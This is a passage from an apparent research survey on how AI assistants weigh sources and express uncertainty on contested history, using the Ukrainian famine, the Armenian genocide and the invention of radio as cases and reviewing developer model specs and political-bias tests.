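Software can easily find copies that keep the original wording. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles and found that about 19% had a near-copy at another outlet. Their method caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded.

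A second method checks whether a later report contains names, dates or figures missing from the earlier one. It detected 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 17% of pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source, because the journalists usually added details. Historians who retell another scholar's findings also add details, so following their footnotes would probably work better than comparing their text.

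Removing copied reports helps a model reject false claims. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into about 15,000 real articles. When they showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from more than half to 9%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. The method in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) also limits the weight of related records before the model answers, but someone has to identify which records are related.

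Assistants already in use still present sources that repeat the same evidence as if they confirmed each other. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness test. In 33% of the answers, citations that seemed to confirm each other came from the same original evidence, and another 12.5% failed to mention a conflict between the sources.

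Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to check answers for both faults. It gave the right overall grade to 83.9% of the answers in their benchmark. They then used its grades to train a model that writes answers, and the share of answers that cited independent sources and missed no conflict rose from 19% to 40%. Detecting copies is therefore at least partly feasible. But their comparison of existing methods lists neither CONFLICTS nor ConflictRAG as checking whether sources are independent. ConflictRAG could therefore count reprints of a claim as evidence that the claim is consistent with other sources.

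### Searching in more than one language

A search may also miss one side of a dispute because its sources are in another language. *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems* (2025) introduced a way to measure the effect of language on search rankings, which is to translate the documents into the language of the question and see how far they rise. The content stays the same, so a document that rises was ranked lower because of its language. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) used this measure and found that search systems mostly favour documents in the language of the question, but also strongly favour English ones.

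Models show a similar preference when they cite sources. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested 48 combinations of model and language. In 28, citation accuracy was highest when the correct document was in the question's language and all the others were in English. The models sometimes preferred a less relevant document because of its language.

Preferring sources in the question's language is often reasonable. People like sources they can read, and *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answered more accurately from a passage in that language than from an English one with the same meaning. But sources on contested history often differ in meaning as well as language. The Romanian and Russian editions of Wikipedia, for example, give different accounts of Soviet rule in Bessarabia.

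Searching in several languages can help. In *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models the BorderLines questions about who owns disputed territories. They compared answers based on Wikipedia passages in the question's language with answers based on passages in English and all the claimants' languages.

For Command-R, agreement between answers in different languages was 64.2% without search. It rose to 74.3% with passages in the question's language and 78.7% with passages in several languages. For GPT-4o, searching only in the question's language lowered agreement from 79.9% without search to 77.2%. Searching in several languages made all four models in the main comparison less likely to favour the country whose language the question used.

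Wikipedia requires its editors to write neutrally, so these passages were probably less one-sided than many web pages. But in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li and colleagues found that models' answers differed more between languages when the search returned state media articles aimed at foreign readers. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also warns that factual conflicts between documents in different languages can prevent a correct answer. A broader search therefore helps most when the assistant can handle the disagreements it finds.

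### A dispute over a death toll

Search results can mix disagreement among researchers with propaganda. Suppose someone asks how many people died in Ukraine in the famine of 1932–33, and the assistant finds six claims.

| Claim on the page | How it fits the taxonomy | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine | Current demographic research | Lead with it |
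| 4.5 million losses in Ukraine | Complementary: includes 0.6 million lost births | Explain the difference |
| 7 million deaths in the Soviet Union | Complementary: covers a larger area | Explain the difference or leave it out |
| 2.6 million deaths in Ukraine | Conflicting research, possibly outdated | Include it in the range and compare the methods |
| 10 million deaths in Ukraine | Misinformation: counts 6.1 million supposed lost births as deaths | Correct it if the user is likely to have seen it |
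| There was no famine | Misinformation: denial of a settled fact | Reject it if the user raises it |

CONFLICTS allows only one conflict type per question. An assistant that labelled the whole question "conflicting research" would summarise all six claims neutrally, which would be false balance. If it chose "misinformation", it might pick one death toll and hide the real uncertainty about the figure. It should therefore classify each claim separately. ConflictRAG comes closer to this by comparing pairs of documents, but one document can contain several claims.

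The assistant should first check what each figure counts, which removes the apparent conflict between 3.9, 4.5 and 7 million. It should then group pages that rely on the same estimate, because a hundred news sites repeating "ten million" may all depend on one announcement. Last, it should compare the remaining estimates and their evidence.

If the assistant mistakes denial for research, it gives the denial unearned credibility. If it mistakes unpopular research for misinformation, it may hide work such as Mark Tauger's on the causes of the famine, which other historians reject but answer with evidence. Khatri and colleagues warn that cheap automatic classification could make it easier to suppress minority views.

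Knowing who published a figure does not always resolve a disagreement between sources. Ukraine's security service announced the figure of 10 million in 2009. It was official and recent at the time, so a system that favoured authority and recency might have ranked it above older academic estimates. To find out why demographers reject the figure, an assistant has to read how it was calculated.

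## Putting uncertainty into words, and what readers take from it

Once an assistant has weighed its sources, it has to tell the user how sure it is. It can give a number ("a 70% chance"), a range ("2.5 to 4 million") or a word such as "probably". It can also attribute a claim to a named historian, or explain what evidence is missing.

Each of these has a weakness. A number can look more exact than the evidence behind it, and a range is unclear without a note on what it covers. Different readers understand the same word differently. Attribution lets the reader look up an argument but doesn't show how many other historians accept it. A statement such as "clerks failed to record many deaths" explains why there is doubt but not how much.

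### Scales for words

In March 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official later asked what odds they had meant. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

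Kent responded by assigning a range of probabilities to each of a few phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. The two scales give different ranges for some of the same words.

| Phrase | Kent | IPCC |
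|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 87–99% | 99–100% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% |
| Chances about even, or about as likely as not | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–33% |

Kent kept the word "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. He therefore wanted analysts to stop writing "serious possibility", which implies odds without stating them. The IPCC similarly tells its authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A historian who can't tell whether Stalin gave a spoken order should say so, because "50%" would suggest that someone had weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

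The IPCC also has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", which authors base on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This suits history, since thin evidence and disagreement are different problems. The death toll in Kazakhstan in 1932–33 is uncertain mainly because the evidence is thin. Historians have many documents on Stalin's intentions towards Ukraine, but disagree about what they show. Where the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC guidance lets authors state a finding as fact, without a qualifier.

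Such scales are hard to apply, even for experts. *Confident, likely, or both* notes criticism that IPCC authors used the vocabulary inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear.

### What readers make of the words

People broadly agree on which phrases express more confidence. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned numbers to 14 expressions of uncertainty, and the group's responses rose steadily as the wording became more confident. People agree less on what number each phrase stands for. A survey in Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms.

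Readers also tend to interpret strong probability terms as less extreme than intended. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms on more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities of 90% or more, but most people took it to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing the numbers beside the words doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as intended without numbers and only 40% with them.

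This matters most for settled facts. If an assistant writes that millions "very likely" died in the Ukrainian famine, many readers may conclude there is a 30% chance they didn't.

Two phrases can also convey similar probabilities but leave different impressions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with "there is a small possibility". In one experiment, 481 British residents took these to mean 24% and 19% on average. But 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist using it disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". The phrases also drew attention to different evidence. When asked to complete the sentence with a reason, 97% of the "unlikely" group chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 20% of the other group.

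Readers may take "It is unlikely that Stalin ordered the famine" as an argument with other historians, while "there is a small possibility that he did" invites them to think of reasons why he might have. Using a number does not remove the problem, because "10–33% probability" directed readers' attention in much the same way as "a small probability".

### Confident wording in five languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) measured how often confidently worded answers are wrong and how often people rely on them. The researchers gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, with examples showing how to add phrases such as "I think" or "I'm sure". Speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

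About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. To measure reliance, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an answer, such as "It is most likely", then chose whether to use that answer or look up the question themselves.

| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | How often people relied on strong wording | Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer |
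|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11% | 66% | 7% |
| French | 16% | 55% | 9% |
| German | 15% | 62% | 10% |
| Japanese | 15% | 79% | 12% |
| Mandarin | 18% | Not tested | – |

The last column is the product of the other two. It is a rough estimate because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia. The researchers left Mandarin out of the reliance test because the models produced too few weak phrases in that language.

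The Japanese results show why a hedge may not have the same effect in another language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, and 59% of its Japanese phrases were weak. But the same bilingual people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging did not protect them. Rathi and colleagues point out that Japanese speakers routinely soften statements with phrases like "I think", which may be why readers discount such phrases.

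Of the phrases GPT-4o added to express certainty or doubt, 80% were strong in Mandarin and 42% in English. This difference is less certain than it looks, because GPT-4o added such phrases to only 23% of its Mandarin answers and 29% of its English ones, and the researchers discarded the rest. When most answers sound certain, readers can learn little from strong wording about which ones are reliable.

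Whether people relied on these answers too much is also debatable. In English, 89% of the strongly worded answers were right, and people relied on strong wording only 66% of the time. But nothing in the wording would help them spot the 11% that were wrong.

Leaving out a hedge also affects readers. Rathi and colleagues report that people tend to rely on plain answers, such as "The answer is A", even more than on strongly worded ones. An assistant that is unsure of a date but states it without a hedge is in effect expressing high confidence in it.

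### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

A hedge can make readers more careful, but its effect depends partly on whose doubt it expresses. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. In two of the groups, the researchers added hedges to a random half of the answers.

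| What participants saw | Their accuracy | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74.2% | – |
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate and less willing to use the system. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance.

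Because the hedges were random, they did not indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped because any caution is useful with a system that is wrong half the time. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised users' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the system was right. On these rough figures, random hedging would help only if the system was wrong more than about a quarter of the time, so an assistant that hedges everything but is wrong less often than that would make its users slightly less accurate.

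Participants also explained the two kinds of hedge differently. Of those who saw impersonal hedges, 52% blamed conflicting information or a hard question and 7% blamed the system's own limits. For first-person hedges, the figures were 41% and 21%. Readers therefore seem to partly distinguish uncertainty in the field from uncertainty in the model.

### Does doubt make people check?

An assistant could mark its doubt claim by claim instead of hedging the whole answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this on 192 people, using eight medical questions and AI answers that were right half the time. One group was shown no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each claim, or highlighting on uncertain words.

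None of these displays made people significantly more accurate. The claim-by-claim diagram also made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. They may have felt that the claims had already been checked. The displays looked very different from one another, so the diagram format itself could be responsible, and sentences that express the same doubts might have a different effect.

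Records of real conversations also suggest that hedges prompt little checking. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 user replies to checkable statements by chatbots. Users asked for support or disputed the statement 29% of the time. After a hedge, the odds that they asked for support instead of carrying on were only about 10% higher. The records don't show whether users clicked on links or searched elsewhere, so they may miss much of the checking.

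Users often had little to check. About 32% of the chatbots' answers appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals was right about two-thirds of the time, and correcting for its errors would reduce the 32% to about 21%. Kent had the same complaint about "reportedly", which doesn't indicate how reliable the report is. "Some historians argue" has the same fault unless the assistant names the historians.

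### Accurate answers can still be slanted

A factually accurate answer can still influence what readers think. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or accurate ones by GPT-4o. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

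Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.14, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. At that size, a randomly chosen reader of the GPT-4o summaries has about a 54% chance of being more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

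Prompting GPT-4o to adopt a liberal viewpoint doubled the effect to 0.28. Summaries written from a conservative viewpoint moved opinions the other way by 0.13, mainly among readers who were already conservative. The ordinary summaries therefore moved opinions about as much as the deliberately conservative ones.

These effects are small and come from one model and two events, and participants gave their opinions right after reading. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell suggests that the effects could compound for people who use chatbots often, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's led readers to different opinions, but not that GPT-4o's were less fair.

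Calibration can't prevent this kind of influence, because it applies only to the claims an answer contains. Suppose eight established facts bear on whether Soviet policy targeted Ukrainians. Four of them each double the odds that it did, and the other four each halve them, so together they leave the odds unchanged. An answer that mentions the first four and only one of the others changes the odds by

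2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 8

A reader who began at 50% would end at 89%. The assistant could be 99% sure of every fact it mentioned and right each time, so its Brier score would be almost perfect.

### Two answers about the famine

Suppose someone asks how many people died in the Ukrainian famine of 1932–33 and whether it was genocide. An assistant that hedges everything might write:

> Estimates of the number of deaths in the famine of 1932–33 range from around 2 million to 10 million, and the true figure may never be known. Some historians believe that Stalin's government may have caused the famine deliberately, while others disagree.

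The answer expresses the same doubt throughout, so a reader can't tell that the deaths are certain and only some of the questions about them are open. Its range includes a figure that demographers reject. It also stacks one hedge on another, with "some historians believe that" and "may have". Kent warned about this habit. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it is likely" works out at 56%.

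An answer that attaches doubt to each claim separately might read:

> Millions of people starved to death in Soviet Ukraine. A detailed reconstruction puts the number at about 3.9 million, and most specialists' estimates fall between 2.5 and 4 million. An exact count is impossible because clerks failed to record many deaths at the height of the famine. Historians disagree about whether the government starved people on purpose and whether it targeted Ukrainians. It exported grain during the famine and stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine. (I think the order to stop them dates from 22 January 1933, but the date is worth checking before you quote it.) Provinces with more Ukrainians also had higher death rates, even when the weather was similar. But the government also cut Ukraine's grain quota and sent back some food. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft found no evidence that Stalin set out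 to starve the peasants. Michael Ellman argues that exporting grain while people starved could count as intent. Nobody has found an order to create a famine, though Stalin may not have put one in writing. Whether the famine was genocide also depends on the definition. The UN convention requires an intent to destroy a group, at least in part. Some scholars ask only whether the government should have known that its actions would have that effect, and Ellman thinks Stalin meets that test.

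Most of the reasons for this wording come from research on climate forecasts and medical questions, and nobody has tested these two answers on readers.

The opening sentence has no qualifier because the evidence is overwhelming, and readers would take even "very likely" as a sign of real doubt. The next sentence gives the figure as "about 3.9 million" because "3.94 million" would make a reconstruction look like a count. It also describes the range as a spread of specialists' estimates, since calling it a 90% interval would imply a precision that nobody has calculated. The answer then gives the reason for the remaining doubt, which shows that the gap is in the records and not in the assistant's memory. A reason may also keep its meaning in Japanese translation better than "I think" would.

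The only first-person doubt is about the date of the order. Historians know the date, so an impersonal hedge would wrongly suggest a gap in the evidence. An assistant that can search should look up the date and remove the hedge.

The phrase "historians disagree" applies only to purpose and targeting. The answer includes evidence on both sides, because leaving out either the food shipments or the pattern of deaths would slant it without making any sentence false. It names historians so that readers can look up their arguments, but two names on opposite sides can look like an even split. The answer gives no proportions because it has no survey of historians to base them on.

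The answer gives no probability that Stalin issued an order, for a similar reason. The phrase "may not have put one in writing" is equivalent to Kent's unmodified "possible", which doesn't specify the odds. The answer discusses genocide in a separate paragraph, without a "probably", because part of the disagreement is about how to define the term.

The answer leaves out the figure of ten million, which the user didn't mention. Its omission of Mark Tauger's argument about natural causes is harder to defend, because an answer to "What caused the famine?" should include it.

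A working version would link to the reconstruction and to each historian's work. The links matter more here than in the hedged answer, because readers who see the doubt explained this carefully could conclude that they have nothing left to check.

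## What standard an assistant should follow on disputed history

Even an assistant that is well calibrated about every sentence it writes must decide which views to include, how much room to give each and whether to reach a verdict. It could report the weight of specialist opinion, present every reasonable position, give the facts and withhold judgement, or adapt its account to the user's country or language. These standards lead to different answers about the invention of the radio and the Armenian genocide.

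Historians agree on most of the facts about how radio was developed. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected radio waves in the late 1880s. Oliver Lodge and Alexander Popov demonstrated receivers in 1894 and 1895, and Guglielmo Marconi applied for a patent in 1896. Who invented the radio depends largely on which step counts as the invention.

From 1915 the Ottoman government deported and massacred its Armenian subjects. Estimates of the death toll range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million, and most scholars who study the events call them genocide. The Turkish state accepts that many Armenians died but blames war, disease and disorder, and rejects the term "genocide".

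In their simplest forms, the standards would produce answers like these.

| Standard | Who invented the radio? | Was the killing of the Armenians genocide? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of specialist opinion | Several people contributed, and Marconi made it a practical system | Yes, according to most scholars, though Turkey denies it |
| Every reasonable position | Popov, Marconi, Lodge and Nikola Tesla each have a case | Depends on whether the denial counts as reasonable |
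| Facts without judgement | The date of each demonstration and patent | Deportations, massacres and a death toll, without a name for them |
| Adaptation to the user | Popov in Russian, Marconi in Italian | Yes in Armenian, no in Turkish |

### The weight of specialist opinion

The case for following specialists is that they have read the documents and most users never will. Specialists on 1915 can read Ottoman Turkish and compare a deportation order with the records of the postwar courts martial, which few people who ask about it can do. They also have professional reasons to expose each other's mistakes. It is easier to check what specialists think than what happened, but the share of them who hold a view is not the probability that the view is true, and the same limit applies to expert panels used for scoring.

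But specialists may share a national or linguistic bias, and the result depends on whom the assistant counts. As an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 English-language works credit Marconi with the radio and the rest credit Popov, while 45 of 50 Russian works credit Popov and the rest Marconi. Marconi's share is 63% if every work counts equally and 50% if each language does. If the assistant counts works equally but finds only a fifth of the Russian ones, his share rises to 83%. The assistant could reach any of these figures while reporting every source accurately, and reading more English works would not reveal the problem.

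The bias matters less when specialists from different countries reach the same conclusion, particularly when it contradicts their own country's official account. Taner Akçam, a Turkish historian who has worked mostly abroad, used Ottoman documents to argue that the killing of the Armenians was genocide. His agreement with Armenian and American scholars is better evidence than agreement among the same number of scholars from one country. Specialists have not converged in this way on who invented the radio, because they disagree about what counts as inventing it. An assistant asked that question would do better to explain what each inventor did than to name one by majority.

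### Wikipedia's rule of due weight

Wikipedia has long applied a version of this standard. Its neutrality policy gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. Editors call this due weight. A view's popularity with the public or with editors doesn't count, and an article can leave out the views of a tiny minority. For example, the article on the Earth doesn't have to discuss the claim that the Earth is flat.

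Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions share a principle of neutrality, but their accounts of history still differ. In 2012 Richard Rogers and Emina Sendijarevic compared articles on the killing of thousands of Bosniak men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995, which international courts have ruled a genocide. The Bosnian article used "genocide" in its title and the Serbian one used "massacre". The Dutch article had the mildest title, "The Fall of Srebrenica", and the Netherlands had its own reasons for discomfort because Dutch peacekeepers had been responsible for protecting the town.

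Editors in each language mostly read sources in that language, so they can all follow the rule and still reach different results, as the Romanian and Russian editions do on Bessarabia. A small edition is also easier for a few people to control. A 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, documented that a group of administrators controlled the Croatian edition for most of the 2010s and played down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled wartime Croatia. Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein argued in 2023 that a few persistent editors had also distorted the much larger English edition's account of the Holocaust in Poland.

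Due weight depends on a prior decision about which sources are reliable, and Wikipedia's editors at least make that decision in public. Anyone can open an article's citations, read the editors' arguments and see who removed a paragraph. An assistant that applied the same rule would weigh sources out of sight, with no talk page where a Bosnian reader could object to a Serbian source. It does have one advantage over the editors, since a single model can read sources in many languages before answering in any of them.

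### Every reasonable position

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, which Taylor Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024, calls a model "Overton pluralistic" if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. This standard is appealing because one company's model may answer the same question for millions of people. If it always gives the majority view, a respectable minority view may disappear from public discussion, even though later evidence may show that it was right.

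Requiring an answer to cover every reasonable claimant works well for the question of who invented the radio. It would rule out the answers in Guey and colleagues' study that admitted a dispute but never mentioned Popov.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Turkish state's denial of the Armenian genocide fails the first test but could pass the second, since the state has taught it to generations of schoolchildren. Under this definition, a government could make a false account count as reasonable by persuading enough of its citizens. An assistant that followed the definition would then create false balance by treating that account as a reasonable answer.

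For claims of fact, an assistant can avoid this by using only the test of evidence. For questions of value, such as whether descendants of the victims are owed reparations, the test of agreement makes more sense. Even then, an assistant that lists the reasonable positions should say what share of specialists holds each one, because a reader who sees two positions in paragraphs of equal length can't tell whether specialists divide evenly or 95 to 5.

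### Facts without a verdict

An assistant could instead state what happened and leave the judgement to the user. Neither historians nor software companies have special authority over what a word like "inventor" ought to mean. Restraint may also help an assistant keep the trust of people who disagree with each other. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some popular models. With a small change to the prompt, many models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

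That research concerns politics, and trust is a poor measure of accuracy in history. Turkish nationalists might trust an answer about the mass killing of Armenians more if it left out the word "genocide". For years American presidents left the word out of their anniversary statements to avoid offending Turkey, until Joe Biden used it in 2021. People who followed the subject understood that leaving it out was taking a position.

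An assistant that withholds a verdict may also leave out a fact. It can report that most scholars of the subject call the deportations and massacres genocide without giving its own opinion. A user who reads about these events but never learns this would probably conclude that the question is more open than it is. By contrast, a dated list of who did what in the invention of radio leaves out very little, because a verdict on who invented it would add only a choice of definition.

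### A different account for each country

The case for adapting answers to the user is stronger than the last row of the table suggests. Users start with different knowledge. A Russian student who has celebrated Radio Day needs to hear how Popov's work relates to Marconi's, while an Italian student may need to be told who Popov was. Countries also decide for themselves what their schools teach, and many would rather not leave that decision to an American company.

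An assistant can explain an event differently in different languages, but its conclusion should stay the same. If it affirmed the Armenian genocide in Armenian and denied it in Turkish, the two groups of readers would get contradictory accounts, and neither would know what the other had been told. It would also deny the genocide to Armenians in Istanbul who ask in Turkish.

To separate the two kinds of adaptation, an evaluator can translate both answers into one language and ask a reader which claims each supports, and how strongly. If the claims and their strength match, differences in examples and background are harmless. A Russian answer that starts with Popov and an Italian one that starts with Marconi pass if both explain what each man did. Two answers fail if one denies the genocide and the other, in a different language, affirms it.

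An assistant should probably apply a different standard to each part of an answer. It should decide claims of fact on specialists' evidence, with some effort to include specialists who write in languages other than the user's. Where people dispute a definition or a value, the assistant can lay out the serious positions and say how common each is. The user's country should affect only what the assistant explains.

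### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers have begun to publish rules on these choices. In the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks the assistant to describe significant views fairly and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This resembles due weight, but acceptance and evidence can conflict. Denial of the Armenian genocide is widely accepted in Turkey despite weak evidence, and the passage doesn't specify whose acceptance counts.

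Other parts of the same version give more weight to evidence. The assistant should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing perspective exists. OpenAI also treats it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An answer that concealed scholars' conclusions about 1915 would probably break that rule.

In one of OpenAI's examples about a disputed event, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. The approved answer describes the "protests and massacre" of 1989 and explains that China censors discussion of them. OpenAI rejects two alternatives, a refusal and a pleasant description of the square's monuments. The example handles state denial sensibly, by reporting the censorship as a fact about China and giving the official silence no authority. But OpenAI abridged the answer, and it contains no death toll. Estimates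 run from a few hundred to several thousand, so an assistant would most need guidance on how to express doubt about the toll.

The objective viewpoint is only a default. In another example from the October 2025 version, a developer who builds on OpenAI's models may instruct the assistant to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know. A ministry could presumably build a one-sided history tutor in the same way. OpenAI restricts itself more in its own products, promising in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. It also explains there that only explicit instructions can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. Typing a question in Turkish is not an explicit instruction to adopt Turkey's account, so under this rule the language alone shouldn't change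 the assistant's factual stance.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) more plainly rejects national versions of the facts. Localization in products such as ChatGPT may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law forces ChatGPT to omit something, each affected answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The policy covers OpenAI's deliberate changes, but offers less protection against unintended differences, such as those a model learns from the text available in each language.

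OpenAI has since revised the Spec at least three times. According to its *Model Release Notes*, a revision of August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user asks why Armenians "invented" the genocide. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and transparency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the first as including truthfulness about the model's uncertainty. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which can conflict on the Armenian genocide because historians are expected to use the word the evidence supports and the social norm in parts of Turkey is to avoid that word.

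In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of the new examples teach little about hard cases because several considerations already settle the answers. The older Tiananmen example has the same weakness. A harder example would ask whether the Ukrainian famine was genocide, since both a refusal to answer and a plain "yes" would misrepresent the scholarship.

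These documents describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January, plays a central part in training its Claude models. It asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence even when official scientific or government bodies disagree. Turkey's official account would therefore carry no weight merely because a state endorses it. The risk is that a model departing from official bodies has to rely on its own reading, which comes from training text in which national narratives may be common.

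The constitution also calls for balanced information on genuinely contested questions, plain statements where the evidence is clear, and a preference for neutral terms over loaded ones. That preference is hard to apply to 1915, because many Turks hear "genocide" as an accusation and many Armenians hear "the events of 1915" as a denial. No term is neutral to both sides, so an assistant has to adopt the one most specialists use.

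xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to them. They told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. That is good advice about Soviet harvest figures. But Holocaust deniers also describe themselves as sceptics of mainstream authority, and an instruction to doubt does not help a model tell a suppressed truth from a discredited claim. In July 2025 xAI briefly added that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, without defining what would substantiate a claim about the past.

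### What the bias tests measure

Developers' tests of political bias show how they interpret their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Anthropic described its goal as "political even-handedness", which means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. Its test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each containing the same request written from opposing political positions. A grading model checked whether Claude had helped both sides equally well.

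Equal help is a reasonable goal for opposing essays on tax policy, but Claude should not give equally good answers when asked to explain why the Armenian genocide happened and why it did not. A better test for history would pair two denials that are equally weak on the evidence but come from rival states. An assistant that firmly rejected Turkey's denial of the genocide but hedged about an equally weak denial promoted by one of Turkey's opponents would be biased, even if every sentence in both answers was defensible.

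The graders can also rate evasive answers as fair. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as a second grader. The two graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader could reward the kind of polite, vague answer about a disputed massacre that OpenAI forbids in its Tiananmen example.

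OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the position that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, framing each topic from five ideological perspectives. A grading model checked the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, expressing a personal political opinion, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than GPT-4o and o3.

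The fourth fault is the awkward one for history, because a good answer on the Armenian genocide does cover the sides unequally. Whether the grader would mark that answer down depends on whether the grader treats denial as a legitimate perspective. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with contested history, so that figure is weak evidence about bias in answers on the subject. If one answer in a thousand concerned a disputed event and a tenth of those were slanted, the slanted answers would make up only 0.01% of the total.

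### Laws about the past

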